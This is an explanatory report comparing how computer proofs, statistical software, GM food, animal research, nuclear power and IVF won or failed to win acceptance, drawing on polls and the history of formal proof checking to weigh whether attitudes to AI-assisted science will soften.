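Longley's programs were wrong, but each gave the same answer every time, so he could compare them. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, and its developers may replace the underlying model, so two scientists who ask it to analyse the same data may get different analyses. Rewording the request can also change the result, though Eddy made a similar complaint in 1991, saying that the tiniest change to a program or its input could produce huge changes in the output.

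Scientists can avoid some of this by asking the AI to write a program for the analysis and saving it. Anyone can then run the program again and get the same numbers, just as with SPSS. But a saved program doesn't help when the AI summarised the literature or suggested an experiment. Results from most specialised models are easier to repeat, since a fixed model that sorts microscope images will sort the same image the same way each time.

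Errors are also harder to trace in AI than in a statistical package. After Longley's test, programmers could find the step that lost the digits and rewrite it. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Scientists can measure how often a specialised model is wrong on examples with known answers, as the particle physicists did, because the model does one task. A chatbot may do thousands, and many of them, such as judging which studies matter most, have no certified answer.

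Velleman thought that even for statistical software, test datasets were "inevitably a failure", because programs would get the right answers on the tests but not necessarily elsewhere. He wanted everyone to use standard, proven algorithms instead. Eddy replied that the standard for computer arithmetic specifies results, not algorithms. AI developers face the problem Velleman described when a model does well on a benchmark but badly in a laboratory, and they have no proven algorithm for reading the literature that they could use instead.

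AI differs most from traditional statistical software in who can choose the method. Velleman explained that users of a traditional package had to specify a model of the data before the analysis could start, even if they chose a bad one. Someone who gives a chatbot a spreadsheet and asks what it shows can leave that decision to the AI, which is what REX's admirers wanted and what the statisticians disliked. Users of specialised models still decide what question to ask, but they can misuse the models, like the biologists who apply AlphaGenome to species it wasn't trained on.

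Generative AI could also reduce misuse. Eddy wanted statistical software that "talks" to the user and helps her do the right analysis, and a chatbot can do this far better than REX could. It can take into account what the data are about, which Pregibon couldn't get software to do. It could have told the chemist why a correlation of 0.998 was no better than 0.994, but he would have had to ask. A user who knows little statistics also may not be able to tell good advice from bad.

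AI also differs from earlier software in whose work it takes over. From the 1950s, physicists relied on people, mostly women, to examine photographs of particle tracks and mark where the particles had gone. By the 1970s collisions were coming too fast for them, and programs replaced them, the HEP Software Foundation explains. This removed a slow step from the physicists' research and left them the parts they valued most. SPSS likewise spared sociologists the arithmetic. AI that proves theorems or chooses hypotheses takes over work that scientists had kept for themselves, so they may not feel the relief that made SPSS welcome.

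## How did mathematicians come to accept proofs done by computer?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem using 1,200 hours of computing that nobody could check by hand. Many mathematicians disliked the result, and some doubted that it counted as a proof. Fifty years later, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as 17 million lines of computer code, and mathematicians certified it within a day.

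### A proof with 1,482 cases

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie first asked in 1852 whether this was true, and the barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879.

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries. Any map with fewer countries could then be coloured with four. He also proved that every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. If that country has three neighbours, erasing one of its borders merges it with a neighbour, and the smaller map can be coloured with four colours. When the border is put back, the three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for the country. So the smallest five-colour map can't contain a country with three neighbours.

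Kempe ruled out a country with four neighbours by swapping colours on part of the map. His argument for five neighbours was wrong, but nobody pointed this out until Percy Heawood did in 1890.

Appel and Haken used a list of larger clusters of countries in place of the country with five neighbours. They had to prove that every map without the simpler cases contains at least one cluster on the list, and that the smallest map needing five colours can't contain any of them. Together, these facts mean no map needs five colours.

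Appel and Haken proved the first fact by hand. They gave each country a number, six minus its number of neighbours. On the only maps that matter here, exactly three countries meet at every corner, so the numbers always add up to 12. They then moved amounts from country to country by fixed rules. This left the total at 12, so at least one country always ended up with a positive number. They went through about 10,000 local arrangements where this could happen and found a cluster from the list in each one.

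A computer proved the second fact. For each cluster, it went through the ways of colouring the ring of countries around it and tried to show that these colourings could be extended to the cluster, if necessary after swapping colours. A ring of six countries has 31 essentially different colourings, and a ring of 14 has 199,291. The published list had 1,482 clusters, and Appel and Haken estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder ones (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*).

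### What troubled mathematicians

When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in August 1976, the audience applauded politely. One attendee, who had expected an ovation, reported that mathematician after mathematician was uneasy about the computer's role. Many suggested, or perhaps hoped, that the printouts contained an error.

The hand-written part of the proof was arguably riskier than the computer's part. Appel's daughter Laurel checked 700 pages of it and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) observes that people were rightly worried about errors in the code, but nobody seemed bothered about errors in the 10,000 cases that people had checked. Appel and Haken wrote that the journal's referees worked through the hand analysis from notes and checked the computer's part by running a separate program.

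Other critics accepted that the theorem was true but complained that the proof didn't explain why. The mathematician Ian Stewart called the answer "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the list of clusters just happened to work. One head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent proof, because the problem was already solved. The Fields medallists who objected to AI companies in 2026 had a similar worry about getting answers before understanding.

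### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer proof of the four-colour theorem meant changing what "proof" means. In a traditional proof, a mathematician can check that every step follows from the ones before. Nobody can do this for the four-colour theorem, because a computer carried out the middle of the proof. Mathematicians accept that part because of what they know about computers. Tymoczko concluded that their knowledge of the theorem rests partly on experiment, as a physicist's knowledge of a measurement does.

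Some philosophers replied that traditional proofs rest on the same kind of evidence. A mathematician who works through a 100-page calculation trusts her memory, notes and attention, all of which can fail. Readers of Kempe's proof could inspect every step, but none found the mistake for 11 years. This reply weakens Tymoczko's contrast but doesn't address Stewart's objection, because someone who follows a traditional proof also learns why the theorem is true.

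Another reply is that an argument is a proof if every step is valid, even if it is too long for anyone to read. That leaves the question of how people can know that every step is valid. A later group of philosophers answered it by distinguishing between searching for a proof and checking it. The search software can be huge and full of errors, as long as something simple and reliable checks what it finds. Computer scientists were already building such checkers.

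### Did older mathematicians hold out?

The best-known evidence that age divided opinion is a story from Wilson's 2002 book about the theorem. When Haken's son Armin lectured on the proof as a graduate student at Berkeley, the over-forties doubted that a proof by computer could be correct, while the under-forties doubted that 700 pages of hand calculation could be. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist and Kenneth Appel's son, quotes the story in *Graph Coloring and Machine Proofs in Computer Science, 1977-2017* and jokes that the dividing line must by now be 80. Kenneth Appel and Haken also thought that mathematicians educated before fast computers resisted most.

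This anecdote describes one audience, and it is backed by two men whose work was under attack. Many of the quotations in Wilson's later article come from interviews by Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who wrote a history of the proof, and some are from older people who welcomed computers. In the mid-1960s, Heinrich Heesch, born in 1906, had the idea of using a computer on the problem. Haken was 48 in 1976. Bill Tutte, who was 59 that year and had doubted the method would work, celebrated the proof in verse.

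Mathematicians became somewhat more accepting of computer proofs over time. *Computers in mathematical proofs* (1989), a post to an online forum about computer risks, described a Scientific American article on this growing acceptance. The article's new example was Clement Lam's proof that a certain geometric pattern of 111 points and 111 lines can't exist. The proof took 3,000 hours on a supercomputer.

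But doubts about the four-colour proof persisted into the 1990s, when Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check it. They gave up after a week, and were most worried by the complicated part that Appel and Haken had done by hand. They wrote their own proof, which used 633 clusters and cut the number of rules for moving the numbers from 487 to 32, and they used a computer for both parts. Anyone could verify it on a home computer in a few hours.

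### What a proof checker does

Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, points out in *Formal Proof* that rerunning a program is weak evidence that it is right, because the most common cause of error is a mistake by the programmer, which recurs on every run. He dealt with this by using a proof checker.

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One such rule is that a proof containing "A" and "if A, then B" may add "B". The rules are so simple that a short program, called the kernel, can apply them. Checking a proof doesn't take the skill needed to produce it, just as anyone can check a finished sudoku for repeated digits, even one they couldn't have solved. The check works the same way whether an expert or a faulty program filled in the grid.

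Gonthier started in 2000 with part of the program that Robertson's team had used. He proved that it met its specification, but then realised that the specification might be wrong, so he formalised the whole theorem, finishing in 2005. The proof has about 60,000 lines, but by Andrew Appel's count a sceptic has to read only 141, which define numbers, maps and colourings and state the theorem. Coq, the program that checks the proof, would reject it if there were an error anywhere else. The sceptic must still trust Coq, but many people have used it on many other proofs, so a fault in it is more likely to have been found than one in a program written for a single theorem.

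Thomas Hales needed the same remedy for his proof of the Kepler conjecture. Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Hales's 1998 proof involved about 5,000 cases, each with its own computer calculation, and the referees said they were 99% sure that it was correct. They were used to computers by then, but they had no way to remove the remaining doubt. Hales therefore led a project to write a formal proof, which was finished in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work and ran to 500,000 lines.

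### The growth of Lean

Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and it is now the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean's library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems, which anyone can use in a new proof without proving them again.

For years, few mathematicians wrote formal proofs because the work was so slow, but AI has changed this. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had taken 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians can now check their own papers in Lean with a subscription to a leading AI model.

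A checker such as Lean can confirm only the statement it is given. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But the code doesn't require the numbers to be positive, and Lean's whole numbers include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement in the code is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a similar slip could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would accept a proof of the easy one.

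Buzzard therefore asks four questions about AI-written Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean's kernel. Lean has had such a fault. Of the 290 OpenAI results from October 2026 that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

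### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude over months of work. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct, after people had answered all four of Buzzard's questions.

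The statement of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so nobody had to work out from the 17 million lines of code what was being proved. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports that he ran his own check on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

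| Theorem | Proof announced | Formal check finished | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 2005 | 29 years |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | 16 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | 21 November 2026 | One day |

The comparison exaggerates the speed-up, because Alpöge's proof was already in Lean and the other two had to be translated. Still, people had little time to develop the old worry about undetected errors in the printouts. A proof written without AI fared worse that day. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, and about eight hours later he added that people using AI models had reported problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

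### Believing without understanding

Complaints like Stewart's continued. Alpöge published no written version because his drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at ten minutes a page, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 21 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought that distilling its ideas would take years. In its statement, the Lean community also looks forward to others explaining those ideas.

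Five days after the announcement, a 76,000-line version appeared, less than half of one per cent of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it. With the help of several AI models, he has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, which still relies on 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove. So the proof may become readable much sooner than its first version suggested, but the four-colour theorem is a reason for caution. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) notes that, fifty years on, everyone is satisfied that the theorem is true, but nobody has found a proof that lets a reader see why.

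Tymoczko's question has also come up again. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof. Buzzard, who is excited about the future of mathematics, writes in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that many of his colleagues seem upset. He sees denial, anger, bargaining and depression among them, though he expects some to say that they aren't grieving.

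### Why laboratories can't copy this

Mathematicians came to accept computer proofs partly because time passed, as the 1989 article suggests. But time alone was not enough, because Robertson's team was still unsure about the four-colour proof and Hales's referees were only 99% sure of his proof. Proof checkers removed those doubts, and they worked just as well for sceptics who had never grown comfortable with computers.

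Laboratory science has no equivalent of a proof checker, which works because everything that makes a proof correct is in its text. Suppose a biologist's AI system reports that a compound slows the growth of tumour cells. Software can check the arithmetic, and a formal proof could show that the analysis program meets its specification, but neither can reveal that someone mislabelled the cells or that the incubator was too warm. Another laboratory has to repeat the experiment, which may take months, and if the results differ, the two teams still have to work out which made the mistake.

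## Which technologies stayed controversial after they became familiar?

Statistical software, computer simulations and computer proofs all met resistance and later became normal, but they are a biased sample, because people who look for precedents tend to remember the technologies that were accepted.

Suppose 20 new technologies alarmed people over the past century and ten of them later won acceptance. A journalist looking for examples thinks of eight of the accepted ones, because she uses them every day, but only two of the ten that stayed controversial or disappeared. Based on these ten examples, she tells her readers that discomfort fades 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

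In Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, the science writer Ronald Bailey argues that the public fears new technologies at first and then embraces them. He cites contraception, artificial insemination and in vitro fertilisation, which all gained acceptance, and predicts that people will also come to accept human cloning and genetically enhanced children. He doesn't discuss genetically modified food, animal research or nuclear power, which people still argued about decades after first hearing of them.

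### Genetically modified food

Companies began selling GM crops in the mid-1990s, and the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) follows public opinion over the next 14 years. Its surveyors used representative samples and questioned 30,800 people in 32 countries in February 2010. The table gives the share who agreed that GM food should be encouraged, excluding people who said they didn't know.

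| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Denmark | 33% | 33% | 35% | 31% | 32% |
| Austria | 22% | 26% | 33% | 24% | 23% |

Support for GM food fell between 1996 and 2010 in 16 of the 17 countries with figures for both years, and rose by one point in Austria. The fall wasn't steady, and in 2002 an observer in Britain or Austria could reasonably have concluded that people were getting used to GM food.

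Across the European Union in 2010, 23% supported GM food, 61% opposed it and 16% didn't know. (The survey report's text mistakenly gives the 2005 figures, 27% and 57%, but its chart shows both years.) 82% had heard of GM food, and 55% had discussed it or looked for information about it. But European shops sold little of it, so most people had heard of it without knowingly eating it. These surveys count against the idea that hearing about a technology makes people comfortable with it, but they can't show whether years of eating GM food would have changed people's minds.

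Doubts about safety predicted opposition much better than doubts about benefits, fairness or naturalness. The surveyors also described two apples that resist disease and so need less pesticide. One had a gene from another species, such as a bacterium, and the other had a gene from wild crab apples. Among people with an opinion, 33% supported the first apple and 55% the second, compared with 27% for GM food in general. The stated benefit may explain why support for the first apple was six points higher than for GM food in general. The source of the gene made a much bigger difference, though hearing the two descriptions together may have widened the gap.

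*Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) found that Europeans kept supporting medical uses of genetic engineering while they turned against GM food.

### Research on animals

Britain passed its first law on animal experiments in 1876, so novelty can't explain why people still disagree about them. Ipsos's *Public Attitudes to Science* series lists GM crops and medical research on animals as topics that consistently polarise the public, and it added AI in 2025.

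Animal research has large and familiar benefits, since companies normally test medicines and vaccines on animals before they test them on people. A parent can be grateful for a vaccine and still object to how scientists treated the animals in the experiments behind it.

Knowing more about a technology doesn't settle the controversy over it either. Ipsos found that men usually felt better informed than women about the technologies in its survey and were generally more likely to stress the benefits. Women, however, were more likely to feel informed about the use of animals in research.

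### Nuclear power

American opinion on nuclear power seems at first to support the familiarity argument. The share who favoured building more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in spring 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). Most of the country's reactors opened in the 1970s and 1980s, so familiarity would have taken decades to win people over.

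Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity". In the first year, 57% did. The public was evenly divided in 2001, and support then rose to 62% in 2010 and fell to 51% in 2022. By 2025 it was back up to 61%, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* The net change over 31 years was four points, about the size of the sampling error.

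Opinion on nuclear power seems to have followed what people thought they needed. Gallup found that support tended to be higher when oil prices were high. In Pew's survey, 40% of supporters said their main reason was that it is clean or low in carbon, while 44% of opponents cited safety. Climate change gave people a new reason to want a technology they had known about all their lives.

Measured support also varies by pollster. *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) found 72% in favour and 28% against. That support is 11 points higher than Gallup found the same year with almost the same question, and the lack of undecided respondents in Bisconti's results may account for some of the gap. Her surveys found opinion about evenly split four decades ago, so they show a more lasting rise in support than Gallup's.

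People are warier of a plant near their home. Gallup (2026) found in March that 45% of Americans would favour one in their area and 53% would oppose it. Support was still clearly higher than in 2001, when 34% were in favour and 63% against.

Supporters of a controversial technology may underestimate how many others agree with them. Bisconti Research (2026) found that 77% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, but only 58% thought that most people in their community did. Scientists who support using AI may make the same mistake when their colleagues hide their own use of it.

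### In vitro fertilisation

People who expect discomfort to fade often cite IVF. According to Reason, a 1969 Harris poll found that a majority of Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. That summer, Time's *To Fool or Not with Mother Nature* quoted a British member of parliament asking "how far we play God".

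Ten days after the first IVF birth, Gallup began polling Americans about the procedure and found 60% in favour and 27% opposed. Interviewers explained the procedure, said that some people opposed it as "not natural" and others favoured it because it let a couple have a child, and asked which view was closer to the respondent's own. The results appear in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a report by the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US government on whether to fund such research.

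The two polls can't show that the birth changed people's minds, because one question was about God's will and the other was about helping a married couple. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that people who tell the story of a public turnaround are rewriting history, and that the first reaction was fascination and approval. Bernard Barber, a sociologist, told the Ethics Advisory Board much the same. Scientists and ethicists had argued about IVF since about 1971, but their concern stayed within "small and knowledgeable elites" until the news of the pregnancy. So most of the public probably never moved from alarm to approval, but formed their first real opinion when a happy couple had a healthy baby.

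Journalists helped IVF gain acceptance. According to *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, a study of the British press, newspapers chose to write about a couple's happiness rather than about laboratory techniques and where they might lead. The baby's health also countered the fear that IVF would cause abnormalities. *A Baby Named Louise* describes how doctors ran more than 60 tests on her in her first days to prove that it had caused none.

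Even in 1978, approval of IVF depended on who would use it. In a separate Harris poll of 1,501 randomly selected American women that August, 52% approved of the procedure and 24% disapproved. About 85% thought doctors should offer it to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children, but only 21% said the same of unmarried couples and 11% of lesbians or homosexuals. And 63% wanted IVF banned until researchers had tested whether it caused birth defects.

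Australia has the best repeated series of polls on IVF. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 polls that asked whether people approved of IVF for married couples who can't have children. Approval was 77% in 1981, fell by eight points the next year amid publicity about discarded embryos, and reached 86% in 2001. By then nearly two in every 100 Australian babies came from IVF. Familiarity may well have contributed to the nine-point rise, but a large majority already approved in 1981.

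Other uses had less support. Between 1993 and 2000, the share of Australians who approved of lesbian women using donor sperm rose from 7% to 31%. Commercial surrogacy, in which a woman is paid to carry another couple's baby, had 30% approval in 1993, about the same as surrogacy in general had in 1982. But the share of Australians who strongly disapproved of using IVF to choose a child's sex rose from 31% in 2007 to 40% in 2016, according to *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia*. These were all uses of the same family of techniques in the same country, so Australians came to accept particular uses.

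The argument over embryos hasn't ended either. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) reports that a quarter of American adults favored a ban on destroying embryos created during IVF, about a third opposed one, and four in ten took neither side.

### Four features that may matter

The table compares the four technologies on features that could explain why IVF won approval so easily.

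| | Who benefits, and can people see it? | Main objection | Can people avoid it? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | Parents, who have a baby to show for it | Moral, plus risk to the baby | Yes | The couple's own doctors |
| GM food | Mostly farmers and seed companies | Risk, plus unnaturalness | Only if shops label it | Regulators |
| Animal research | Patients, who never see the experiments | Moral | Hardly, if they take medicines | Scientists and government inspectors |
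| Nuclear power | Everyone on the grid, but the electricity looks the same | Risk | Not if they live near a plant | Power companies and regulators |

Visible benefit is the best-supported explanation for why some technologies gained acceptance and others stayed controversial, because opinion differed when only the purpose changed. Europeans backed genetic engineering for medicine but not for food, and American women backed IVF for couples who couldn't have children without it. Benefit isn't enough on its own, however, since animal research has remained controversial despite its benefits.

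Objections about risk can fade when the feared harm doesn't happen. Healthy births showed that IVF was not producing the birth defects people feared, but they didn't address the objection that discarding embryos is wrong. Fears about risk can also last. Most of the European public still thought GM food was unsafe after regulators had assessed it.

Trust may explain the difference. The European Commission's report attributes a crisis of confidence in the 1990s to regulatory failures, including contaminated blood and BSE ("mad cow disease"). People who had just seen officials mishandle BSE had little reason to believe them about GM maize. The same report found more support for GM food in countries that grew GM crops and less in most countries that banned them. Governments could be shaping opinion or following it.

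There is less evidence on avoidance. Americans oppose a nuclear plant in their own area more than nuclear power in general. People who disliked IVF could decline it, and in 1978, 18% of Americans who would not have used it themselves still favoured it.

These four cases can suggest a pattern but can't prove one. Even if each feature had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and four cases cover at most four. IVF also differs from the others on several features at once, so we can't tell from these cases which one made the difference. The selection is also biased, since three of the cases were included because they stayed controversial. They show that familiarity doesn't always bring acceptance, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

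### Where AI-assisted science falls

AI-assisted science is not one case, because specialised models and generative AI differ on these features, and so do scientists and the public.

| | Who benefits, and can people see it? | Main objection | Can people avoid it? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised models, for scientists | Users, who can test the predictions | Risk of error | Often | Developers, who can publish error rates, and authors |
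| Specialised models, for the public | Patients and anyone who checks the forecast, but few know AI helped | Risk of error | No | Drug regulators and weather services |
| Generative AI, for scientists | Users, who save time, while colleagues get more papers to review | Risk of error, plus moral objections about jobs, skills and copyright | In principle, but many fear falling behind | Authors, who often don't disclose it |
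| Generative AI, for the public | Mostly scientists and AI companies | Risk of error, plus doubts about delegating scientists' work | No, and they may never know | Scientists, journals and AI companies |

To the public, specialised AI models look most like medical biotechnology, which Europeans continued to support. In both cases, people can easily see why the purpose is valuable, and an independent body checks the result. A regulator requires the same trials for a drug whether a chemist or a model proposed the molecule. Americans' support for AI in weather forecasting and drug development fits this comparison.

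Generative AI in publicly funded research looks more like GM food. The producers get most of the benefit, and outsiders can't easily tell which products contain it, so they have to trust institutions to catch the mistakes. That trust has slipped in Britain, where the share of people who trust scientists in private companies to follow rules fell from 57% in 2019 to 48% in 2025, according to Ipsos. The comparison is imperfect because many people use chatbots for their own purposes, whereas European shoppers had little reason to want GM food. People who find chatbots helpful every day may be more relaxed about scientists using them, unless they have noticed made-up information in the answers.

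Many Americans favour nuclear power but not in their own area. Similarly, a biologist may be glad that generative AI proves theorems but object when it starts to design her experiments. Researchers could test whether scientists feel this way by surveying them about AI in their own field and in others.

The moral objections to using AI in science resemble those to animal research. A scientist who thinks AI companies stole training data may still use a result that AI produced, just as people who dislike animal experiments take medicines that depended on them. If that comparison holds, the disagreement could last a long time without stopping the work. British law has regulated experiments on animals for 150 years, and the public is still divided over them.

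## Have attitudes softened as AI use has grown?

Americans use AI far more than they did five years ago and are more concerned about it. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked them six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Almost all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023.

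The table compares this share with two measures of familiarity. The figures for people who had heard a lot about AI come from Pew Research Center (2025), and the ChatGPT figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

| Year | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50 to 64 | Had heard a lot about AI | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
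| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | 26% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 33% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 40% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 47% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | – | 44% |

The question asks how people feel about AI, though in daily life rather than in science. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the 2021 survey asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew had changed that wording by 2022, so the change can't explain the jump in 2023.

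OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just before the jump in concern, but using it probably wasn't the main cause. Only 18% of adults had used it in 2023, so nearly eight in ten of those users would have had to become more concerned than excited to account for the whole jump. News and conversation about AI probably had more effect.

Chatbot use has kept growing since then, from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. The real growth may be larger, because Pew changed this question too. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would probably have said yes in 2024 but no in 2026.

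Concern stayed level while use grew by half, which is better evidence against a large calming effect from familiarity than against a small one. Suppose that starting to use a chatbot made people ten percentage points less likely to be more concerned than excited. About 16% of adults started between 2024 and 2026, so the national figure would fall by only 1.6 points, which is within the 2026 survey's margin of error. An effect of 30 points would lower the figure by nearly five, and Pew would have detected that unless something else was making people more worried.

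### Younger Americans became more worried

Two age groups also moved in opposite directions while the average stayed level. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. In the older group, the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%, so most of the change was towards feeling both equally. Figures for age groups are less precise than those for all adults, but a 12-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

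In 2024, 39% of adults under 30 and 59% of those aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI. Over the next two years, the gap shrank from 20 points to four because young adults became more worried. The youngest adults also saw the most risk in the Wisconsin survey. These results weaken the case for expecting the public to grow calmer as younger people replace older ones.

Young adults may be worried about AI because of jobs. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Lack of exposure does not explain their worry, because adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%). Using a chatbot every day would not ease a worry about jobs, and a chatbot that worked well might make it worse.

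### Views of AI scientists barely changed

Walter and colleagues tested whether Americans view AI scientists negatively only because the field is new. They asked people to rate AI scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 points covering five qualities: credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to the country and the respondent. A national probability panel supplied 1,555 respondents in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025. The table shows four of the 13 average ratings. Higher ratings are more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people expect them.

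| Point | AI science, 2024 | AI science, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 |
| Benefit to the respondent | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 |

The overall rating of AI scientists did not change significantly, even though more Americans had started using AI. Walter and colleagues concluded that the negativity "reflects more than just a passing moral panic".

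However, one year is a short time over which to measure change, and 12 of the 13 ratings were slightly higher in 2025. On average they rose by about 0.06 points, while AI science remained about 0.33 points behind science in general. If that rise were real and continued, AI scientists would catch up in about five years. The study makes a quick recovery unlikely, but its results are consistent with a slow one. Its questions were also about people who build AI, not those who use it in research.

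### Health care and the British public

Patients have become less open to AI while relying on it for advice. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that 42% of American adults were open to AI as part of their own health care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. The polling company SSRS surveyed a probability sample of 1,007 people in 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the ten-point drop is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

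In the same survey, 51% of respondents had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. So at least 9% had done this despite not being open to AI in their own care. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because someone may be happy to ask a chatbot questions at home but want a doctor to decide on their treatment.

Ravi Tripathi, who heads health informatics at Ohio State's medical centre, blames the drop on the hype cycle, in which early excitement about a technology gives way to disappointment and then to realistic use. He expects openness to rise again over the next two to five years. His explanation fits a fall from 52%, but not Pew's series, in which excitement was never high. In 2021, only 18% of Americans were more excited than concerned.

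British opinion hasn't softened either. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who see more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. The polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 people in 2026. The earlier figures probably come from the 1,090 UK adults it interviewed in October 2023 for a survey published by the UK government (2023). With samples this size, chance could produce a difference of nearly four points, so the evidence that opinion has hardened is weak.

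In the King's survey, Gen Z, people born from about 1997 onwards, were more likely than older generations to use AI regularly, but also more likely to see more risks than benefits in it and to limit their use. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) adds that Gen Z were overwhelmingly confident in their ability to use it. Across all ages, 42% deliberately limited how much they used AI. The most common reason was concern about privacy and security (29%), followed by a preference for working as they already did (22%).

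Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who co-wrote the report, says companies are wrong to assume that the people most familiar with a technology will like it most. Comparing generations can show that heavy users are often uneasy, but it can't show that using AI fails to reassure them, because Gen Z might be even more worried if they used it less.

### Researchers expect less of AI but use it more

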